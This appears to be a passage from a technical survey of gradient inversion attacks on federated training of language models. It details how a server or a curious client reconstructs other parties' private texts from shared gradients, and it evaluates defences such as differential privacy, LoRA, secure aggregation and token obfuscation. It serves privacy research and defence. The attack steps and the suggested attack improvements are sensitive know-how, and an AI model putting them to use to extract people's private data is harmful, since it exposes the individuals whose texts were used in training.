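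Minimising the distance helps most with models whose positions all attend to one another. An observer who knew only the set of tokens in two 16-token texts would have to consider about $10^{35}$ arrangements. *TIGER* adjusts all the vectors of the batch together, with an extra term that requires them to cover the whole gradient subspace. Without that term, several reconstructions tended to converge to the same text. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, ROUGE-1 was 90.8 for one 16-token text and 60.3 for 16 such texts. LAMP scored 9.8 and 23.3 in the same settings, so a score of around 20 means little here. No batch had more than 256 tokens. The method depends on the same subspaces, so it has the same limit at $d$.

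### One client against the others

The November 2026 attack by Shrikanth and colleagues targets batches above that limit. The observer is a client that subtracts its own gradient from the average to get the other clients' average gradient, $R_0$. The attack needs a model with parallel-residual layers and works best with separate embedding and output matrices.

The attack starts with the set of tokens whose rows in the embedding gradient are non-zero. It then uses the gradient of the first MLP to solve for a vector $d_v$ for each token $v$, which is the sum of that token's loss gradients at the first layer's output.

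A beam search then starts from every token in the set. It scores the continuation of a prefix $x$ by a token $v$ as

$$\cos\big(\phi(h_x),\, \phi(-o_v)\big) + \lambda \log p_\theta(v \mid x)$$

where $h_x$ is the hidden state after the prefix and $o_v$ is the token's row in the gradient of the output matrix. The reversed row $-o_v$ resembles the hidden states that preceded $v$ in the private texts. The function $\phi$ is meant to make the resemblance clearer by rescaling the coordinates and removing the directions that the rows share most strongly. The observer runs the search with four small values of $\lambda$ and pools the results.

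Most of the pooled sentences are wrong, so the attack checks each one against the gradient. If the client trained on a sentence, the sentence's gradient should be in the average at a single scale $\beta$. For each token in the candidate, apart from the last, the observer computes the embedding row $g_v$ that the candidate alone would produce and fits it to the observed row $r_v$:

$$\beta_v = \frac{g_v \cdot r_v}{\lVert g_v \rVert^2}$$

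The same $\beta_v$ must also fit the token's $d_v$. The observer accepts the sentence if at least three tokens fit, their scales agree, and one of them is near the end. The last condition rules out a correct but incomplete prefix.

In the toy model, suppose one client trained on "the cat sat" and another on "the dog ran", and that the second text gives "the" a position gradient of $(0.3, 0.1, -0.1)$. In the average of the two clients, the row for "cat" is $(-0.15, 0.2, 0.05)$, exactly half of what "the cat sat" produces alone, so $\beta_{\text{cat}} = 0.5$. The row for "the" is $(0.25, 0, -0.05)$. Its best scale is 1, and the fit is poor because the row mixes two texts. A correct sentence therefore fails the check unless it has several words that no other remaining text contains.

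This is why subtraction helps. The observer removes the accepted sentences from the original average,

$$R = R_0 - \sum_{x} \beta_x\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x)$$

and runs the whole search again on $R$. Subtracting half of the gradient of "the cat sat" leaves $(0.15, 0.05, -0.05)$ in the row for "the". That is exactly half of the row for "the dog ran", so "the" now fits the second text. The loop ends when a pass finds no new sentence.

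### Results above the limit

Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly from an average over $4d$ tokens. Only one of their configurations has exactly that ratio of tokens to $d$, GPT-J-6B with 16 clients that each trained on 64 texts of up to 16 tokens, so 80.2% probably means about 821 of 1,024 texts. They counted every text at its maximum length, so the true ratio is lower if any texts were shorter.

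The attack on Pythia-160M recovered, word for word, a street address, phone numbers and a note about a doctor's appointment from one update averaged over 128 Enron emails.

In the main test, with 128 film-review texts on Pythia-160M, the first pass found 51 sentences and seven more passes found another 49. The attack can't do without the comparison with the output rows, but other parts had mixed effects:

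| Change | Exact sentences out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Full method, film reviews | 100 |
| Beam width 2 instead of 4 | 87 |
| Beam width 8 or 16 | 104 |
| Single $\lambda$ of 0.1 | 32 |
| No $\phi$, film reviews | 111 |
| No $\phi$, Enron emails | 52 (123 with it) |
| No $\phi$, medical articles | 29 (117 with it) |

The film reviews repeat many phrases. Shrikanth and colleagues note that $\phi$ tends to reduce recovery on such data and improve it on less repetitive data, but they leave a systematic study to future work.

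The older attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any configuration, even below $d$, but for the span test this partly reflects the scoring. The test can't detect the last token of a text in next-token training, so a sentence it otherwise recovers perfectly counts as a failure. The new attack still did better in almost all settings on BLEU-2 and ROUGE-2, which give credit for partial recovery. The researchers had no original code for *SOMP* and had to reimplement it.

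Recovery falls as the averaged gradient covers more text. On Pythia-160M, the attack recovered 42 of 512 film-review texts of up to 16 tokens, and recovery approached zero on the largest averages. How the texts were divided among clients made little difference. With texts of up to 8 tokens, the attack recovered 43.2% of 512 texts when many clients had 8 each, and 40.8% when four clients had 128 each.

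The check that keeps out false sentences also becomes less reliable on longer texts. The attack recovered all 32 Enron texts at maximum lengths from 16 to 48 tokens, but its precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and to 66.7% at 96. The abstract's claim of 100% precision thus holds for short texts.

On GPT-2, the reduced attack, which does not use the MLP gradient, accepted 57 sentences over three datasets and four batch sizes. Of these, 38 were exact, and none came from batches of 512. On Mistral-7B, it found 7 sentences in the smallest configuration of 32 texts. Mistral has sequential layers but separate input and output matrices, so the weak results on GPT-2 are probably not due to tied embeddings alone.

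### Where each method runs out

| Method | Gradient it needs | Limit on one update |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero embedding rows | embedding matrix, untied | none from $d$ |
| *DAGER* | attention, first two layers | fewer than $d$ tokens, or at most $r$ with LoRA |
| *TIGER* | attention, first 15 layers | fewer than $d$ tokens |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | embedding matrix, output matrix, first MLP | distinct tokens no more than the MLP's width |

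The last limit determines whether the vectors $d_v$ have a unique solution. Staying below it does not guarantee success, because a common word's $d_v$ still mixes all the sentences that contain it.

The 128 film-review texts used with Pythia-160M had 866 distinct input tokens, more than the model's 768 hidden dimensions, so even the first-layer span test would accept the whole vocabulary. But the MLP has 3,072 coordinates, so the equations for $d_v$ can still have a single solution. The number of distinct tokens also grows more slowly than the amount of text, since most words in each new sentence have already occurred.

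A server that sees each client's update separately often doesn't need the newer method. Each of the four clients in that test had 32 texts of up to 16 tokens each, or at most 512 tokens in total, and the span test can handle a batch of that size.

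## Defences and what they cost

A server that sees each client's update separately can use the older attacks, so most defences change the update before it leaves the client. This usually makes the trained model worse. For language models, researchers measure the decline by perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

### Pruning and sign compression

Pruning sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero. Gupta and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with batches of 16 WikiText sentences and read the token set from the rows that were still non-zero.

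| Entries removed | Perplexity | Token precision | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 11.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 12.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99.9% | 15.34 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 99.99% | 19.21 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Pruning never turns a zero into a non-zero entry, so precision stays at 1.00. A token disappears from the set only if pruning removes all 768 entries in its row. If the client prunes each matrix separately, removing the smallest 90% of entries from GPT-2's embedding gradient removes only zeros, because a batch of this size fills at most 1.2% of its 38.6 million entries. Pruning 99.99% leaves about 3,900 entries, an average of at least six per token in the batch. One entry is enough to identify a token.

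Like FILM's other token figures, these fit a model with separate embedding and output matrices. With tied embeddings, pruning would probably help the observer, because it first deletes the gradient rows with small norms, which belong mostly to tokens absent from the batch.

Two related techniques save bandwidth. Sign-SGD sends only the sign of each gradient entry, and GradDrop discards a fixed share of the smallest entries. *Revealing and Protecting Labels in Distributed Training* tested both against the RLG attack, using batches of ten photographs on the image network EfficientNetB0 and single recordings on an untrained speech model.

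| Defence | Images: precision | Images: recall | Images: exact sets | Speech: precision | Speech: recall | Speech: exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.998 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Sign-SGD | 0.010 | 1 | 0% | 0.504 | 0.181 | 10.4% |
| GradDrop, 50% | 0.999 | 0.843 | 17% | 0.857 | 1 | 88.1% |
| GradDrop, 90% | 1 | 0.294 | 0% | 0.997 | 0.981 | 86.6% |

Sign-SGD works because replacing gradient values with their signs destroys the low rank that RLG needs. On EfficientNetB0, which has 1,280 hidden dimensions and 1,000 classes, the matrix of signs can have a rank close to 1,000, which lets a plane separate any class from the others. A precision of 0.010 with a recall of 1 means that RLG returned nearly all 1,000 classes.

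GradDrop hardly affected the speech model. An untrained model gives each absent word piece a tiny probability, so the large gradient entries are in the rows of the pieces that are present, and GradDrop keeps those. The image network was trained and probably gave many of the true labels a high probability, so their entries were small enough to drop.

Neither technique hides the other token signals. Sign-SGD preserves the signs of an output bias gradient, so a negative entry still proves that a token was predicted. The zero rows of the embedding gradient also remain recognisable. If the client sends one bit per entry and writes zero as a plus, the row of an absent token becomes 768 pluses, which practically never happens for a token that occurred. Sign-SGD therefore defends against RLG and similar rank-based methods, but an attacker can still read tokens from the embedding rows.

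### Noise and the threshold test

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of a computation. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example and any set $O$ of outputs,

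$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in O] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, one example can make an observation at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, so the formal guarantee is weak.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train neural networks with this guarantee. It scales down any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $\kappa$, a step called clipping, and then adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum over the $B$ examples in the batch:

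$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\, \lVert g_i \rVert / \kappa)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 \kappa^2 I)\right)$$

After this step every row of the embedding gradient is non-zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore take the largest entry in each row, ignoring its sign, and report the token if that entry exceeds

$$\tau = \sigma \sqrt{2 \log d}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The largest of $d$ noise values is typically a little below the threshold $\tau$, so a row that exceeds it probably contains more than noise. With 768 dimensions, $\tau$ is about $3.65\,\sigma$.

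| $\varepsilon$ | Perplexity | Token precision | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 11.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 11.98 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 12.86 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 14.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 16.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding noise hides far more tokens than pruning does for the same loss of quality. Pruning 99% of the entries and adding noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ both give a perplexity of about 12.8, but the observer finds every token after pruning and 17% of them after noise is added.

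The recall figures may understate the leak, though, because the threshold formula is inconsistent with the reported precision. If $\sigma$ were the standard deviation of the noise in the gradient the observer sees, about 19% of pure-noise rows would have an entry above $3.65\,\sigma$. That would produce more than 9,000 wrong tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary and limit precision to about 6%. The reported 0.97 suggests that the actual threshold was much higher relative to the noise, which could happen if $\sigma$ was the value before DP-SGD divides by the batch size. A lower threshold would then have found more tokens. With $\sigma$ measured in the observed gradient, a threshold of $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log (Cd)}$, or about $5.9\,\sigma$, is enough to keep the expected number of false alarms over the whole vocabulary below one.

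An observer could also use the length of the whole row instead of its largest entry. If every entry of a token's row is half the noise's standard deviation, no single entry stands out, but the sum of the 768 squares is about five standard deviations above the average for noise alone.

*TIGER* measured how adding Gaussian noise to each gradient entry affected the accuracy of a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed until the standard deviation exceeded $10^{-2}$, and it approached chance at 1. At $10^{-3}$ the attack still recovered part of the text, with ROUGE-1 scores of 38.1 on two texts and 27.8 on four. The paper did not test the attack at higher noise levels, so a client might be able to add about ten times as much noise with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise without clipping the gradients does not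 give a formal privacy guarantee.

Texts were harder to recover from the encoder EmbeddingGemma-300M, in which all positions attend to one another. Noise of $10^{-5}$ nearly halved *TIGER*'s ROUGE-1 on one text, to 48.1. On 16 texts, it lowered the score to 22.3, about the same as LAMP's.

In all of these tests the client adds the noise itself. If the server adds it after averaging, the other clients see noisy models but the server still sees the original updates.

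### Why noise is expensive for embedding matrices

Noise also removes the computational benefit of sparse embedding gradients. A GPT-2 client with 16 short sentences has at most 624 non-zero rows out of 50,257, so it can compute, store and send only about 1% of the matrix. According to Ghazi and colleagues, software implements the embedding lookup by reading and writing individual rows, and Google's TPU chips have dedicated hardware for this. DP-SGD adds independent noise to all 38.6 million entries, so the client must process and send the whole matrix. Without noise, a client that sends only the non-zero rows to save bandwidth also reveals its token list.

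Ghazi and colleagues propose two methods that keep most rows at zero. DP-FEST selects the most frequent tokens before training and adds noise only to their rows. The frequencies can come from public text or from a private selection step on the training data. DP-AdaFEST selects the rows anew for every batch:

1. For each example, mark the tokens whose gradient rows are non-zero. Limit how much one example can contribute to the marks in total.
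2. Add up the marks over the batch, and add noise to each token's count.
3. Set to zero the rows of all tokens whose noisy count is below a threshold.
4. Clip the remaining gradients, and add noise only to the surviving rows.

The second and fourth steps both use private data. With noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, they cost as much privacy as one DP-SGD step with noise

$$\sigma = \left(\sigma_1^{-2} + \sigma_2^{-2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

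For example, $\sigma_1 = 2$ and $\sigma_2 = 1$ give the same guarantee as DP-SGD with $\sigma = 0.89$. Choosing the rows therefore uses part of the privacy budget, but the model receives much less noise in total.

On benchmarks from online advertising and language understanding, the two methods made the gradient more than a million times smaller than DP-SGD's, at comparable accuracy. The largest reductions probably come from advertising models, whose tables can have millions of rows. A language model's gradient could hardly shrink that much, because keeping one row out of 50,257 makes it only 50,257 times smaller.

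An observer can still list the non-zero rows, but the list now reveals less. If DP-FEST selects its tokens from public text, the list reveals nothing about the client, though rare words get no training. DP-AdaFEST tends to drop a token that occurs in only one example and sometimes keeps an absent one. However, the guarantee covers one example at a time. If all 50 emails in a client's batch end with the same surname, the surname's count may well exceed the threshold.

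### Freezing the embedding matrix

Gupta and colleagues themselves propose freezing the embedding matrix during training, so that the client sends no embedding gradient. FILM then has no token set, and its search is no better than having the model generate text from the whole vocabulary. How much freezing worsens the model's performance depends on whether the model already has useful embeddings. The table gives perplexities for GPT-2.

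| Dataset | From scratch, trained embeddings | From scratch, frozen | Pretrained, trained embeddings | Pretrained, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 27.31 | 118.69 | 11.40 | 11.48 |
| Enron | 15.16 | 69.17 | 7.09 | 7.30 |

Freezing the token vectors does little harm in fine-tuning, which is most of the federated work on large models, because a pretrained model already has good vectors that further training would change only slightly. A model trained from scratch starts with random vectors, and freezing them prevents it from ever learning that "cat" and "dog" are similar.

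GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, so freezing that matrix removes both gradients. If a model has separate matrices, a client that freezes only the embedding matrix still sends the output gradient, which can reveal the predicted tokens through RLG or the signs of a bias gradient. In next-token training, these are nearly the same tokens as the inputs. The client would have to freeze both matrices, and the experiments on GPT-2 do not show how that would affect a model with separate ones.

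Freezing also does nothing against attacks that use other layers, such as gradient matching and the span test of *DAGER*.

A client could go further and freeze the first few transformer layers. That should slow the span test but not stop it. The observer has the parameters, so it can run each candidate prefix through the frozen layers and test the result against the first attention gradient the client sends. But it could no longer shortlist tokens in advance, so it would have to try the whole vocabulary at every position.

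### What small adapters still leak

LoRA trains only thin adapter matrices and usually leaves the embedding and output matrices frozen. A LoRA client therefore sends neither of the two token signals, even if it chose LoRA only to save memory and bandwidth.

The span test still works on LoRA gradients if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank. At a rank of 8, a common default, a single 16-token sentence is too long. The columns of the gradient then span only part of the space of the true inputs, so even the correct tokens fail the test. Low rank therefore protects against the exact test, but each layer's gradient still contains some information about the text, and methods such as *FedSpy-LLM* combine this information through gradient matching.

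In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues took the role of a server that sees individual updates and attacked image transformers that clients fine-tuned with LoRA. The low-rank gradients carried less information than full gradients, and the frozen position embeddings did not reveal where each image patch belonged. The team still reconstructed images by combining position-related gradients with a generative model that favours realistic pictures, and concluded that LoRA alone does not prevent leakage.

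Sami and colleagues attack LoRA on text using a malicious server that tampers with the pretrained model and the adapter before sending them out. The server recovered two users' 16-token texts word for word from the sum of their gradients, and the attack does not require the number of tokens to be below the LoRA rank. An honest-but-curious server could not carry out this attack, but a client that relies on LoRA for privacy has to trust the server to send an unaltered model.

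Adapters also affect how much the finished model memorises, which matters for attacks such as FILM that use the model itself in their search. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with a LoRA rank of 32 and measured whether they completed private text. The 13B model leaked much more right after training, and the 8B model did so later. The researchers attribute the lower leakage of smaller models to slower learning with fewer trainable parameters, so this protection comes with a less capable model.

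According to *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026), combining LoRA with differential privacy often severely degrades performance, even though fewer parameters need noise. The paper proposes updating the two LoRA matrices alternately instead of together, and reports better results than earlier private LoRA methods.

### Secure aggregation and the union of tokens

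Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any one of them. In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

Suppose one client trains on "the cat sat" and another on "the dog ran", and the first entries of their embedding-gradient rows for "the" are 0.2 and 0.3. One client adds a mask of 7.3 and the other subtracts it, so the server receives 7.5 and −7.0. Neither number reveals anything about the client that sent it, but their sum is still 0.5. In the summed gradient, the rows for "the", "cat" and "dog" are nonzero, while those for "sat" and "ran" are zero because neither client used them as inputs. The server therefore learns the union of the two clients' input tokens, but not which client used "dog".

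The union of clients' token lists protects people only if enough clients take part. In a round with thousands of phones, the server might see that somebody typed the name of a rare disease. In a group of three hospitals, the same word could be enough to identify the hospital, and a hospital that colludes with the server can remove its own words from the union. Masks also use more bandwidth, because a client has to mask and send every row to avoid revealing which tokens it used. Gupta and colleagues note that cryptographic protection can guarantee security against gradient inversion, but often slows training and needs a special setup.

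Secure aggregation works well with noise because clients can split the noise between them. If 100 clients each add independent noise with a tenth of the required standard deviation, the variances add up and the sum has the full amount. The server cannot read any individual masked update, and the model receives only as much noise as it would if a trusted server added it once.

Summing alone does not protect whole sentences from another client, as the main test of Shrikanth and colleagues showed on an average of four clients. They repeated that test with other common defences:

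| Change | Exact sentences out of 128 |
|---|---|
| none | 100 |
| gradient clipping | 100 |
| averaging weighted by client size | 101 |
| Gaussian noise, every tested level | 0 |
| FedAdam on the server | 0 |

Clipping fails because it multiplies a gradient by a single number. This doesn't change which rows are zero or the direction of any row, and the attack estimates the scale of each sentence anyway.

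The experiment shows that noise stops this version of the attack, but a version adapted to noise might still recover tokens or parts of sentences at the lower noise levels. The attack takes its token set from the non-zero rows, so any noise expands that set to the entire vocabulary. Shrikanth and colleagues did not add a threshold test to the attack, and they counted only sentences recovered exactly.

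FedAdam, in which the server applies the Adam optimiser to the averaged gradient, defeats the attack because Adam's first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient's entries. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that this shows only that the current attack fails, since a different attack could account for the optimiser. The other clients can still read the union of tokens from the rows that changed. FedAdam gives no protection against the server, which has the averaged gradient before it applies the optimiser.

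### Training on substitute words

A client can also change the text instead of the gradient. GHOST, the method of *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, replaces every token with a "shadow" token that means something else but has a similar effect on the model. The client then trains on the altered text, and the observer can recover at most that. GHOST works in two steps:

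1. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the 70 tokens with the closest embeddings. It removes those that share too many neighbours with the original token, those that have the original among their own 70 closest, and other forms of the same word, such as "went" for "go". If none remain, it widens the search.
2. For each text, it starts from random shadow tokens. At each position, it tries every candidate and keeps the one that brings the model's hidden states, over all layers, closest to those of the original text. It repeats this until the improvement becomes small.

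In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". Across 21 models and six datasets, the altered texts shared between 1% and 12% of their words with the originals, measured by ROUGE-1. *DAGER*'s ROUGE-1 score on Enron sentences fell from 1.00 to 0.04 on GPT-2 and from 0.96 to 0.02 on Llama-2 7B.

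The researchers compared GHOST with gradient noise and with random pruning that drops 99% of the gradient. The first three rows give accuracy, where higher is better, and the last two give perplexity.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Noise | Random pruning | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, film reviews | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| BERT-base, tweets | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| BERT-large, question topics | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
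| GPT-2, Enron | 11.05 | – | 10.82 | 19.12 |
| Llama-2 7B, Enron | 3.42 | – | 3.40 | 5.64 |

Pruning had smaller drawbacks than GHOST, but *DAGER* recovered as much text with pruning as without it. That is surprising, because deleting random entries should move the columns of the attention gradient out of the subspace that *DAGER* tests. The pruning may have barely affected the gradients that the attack uses. An error in *DAGER*'s code prevented it from running on noisy gradients, so the comparison with noise covers only the BERT models.

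The perplexity figures may be misleading. The paper gives the original Llama-2 7B a perplexity of over seven million on the Enron sentences. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give 32,000, so the calculation probably included padding. If the later measurements also included padding, the fine-tuned models had many easy tokens to predict, and their perplexity on real words is higher than the table shows. It is therefore unclear whether a text generator fine-tuned on GHOST's output is better than one without fine-tuning. The classification results are more convincing because the accuracies are well above chance.

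GHOST offers no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy. The paper's theorem on protection gives an upper bound on the difference between the gradients of the original and altered texts, which does not rule out a difference of zero. The evidence for protection is therefore experimental.

The experiments include five attacks by an observer who knows the method, its settings and the complete altered text. Four replace each shadow token with one of the tokens it could stand for, chosen at random or by similarity. The fifth trains a Llama model on similar public data to translate altered text back. The highest ROUGE-1 across all models and datasets was 0.29, much higher than without these attacks but far from recovering the text.

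All five omit a check the observer could make. GHOST has no secret key, so an observer can run it on a guess at the original text and compare the result with the altered text. The random starting point makes the comparison inexact, but the hidden states should still be close if the guess is right. Searching for fluent sentences that pass this check would resemble the attacks that rebuild text from a token set, except that the search would use a list of possible originals for each position.
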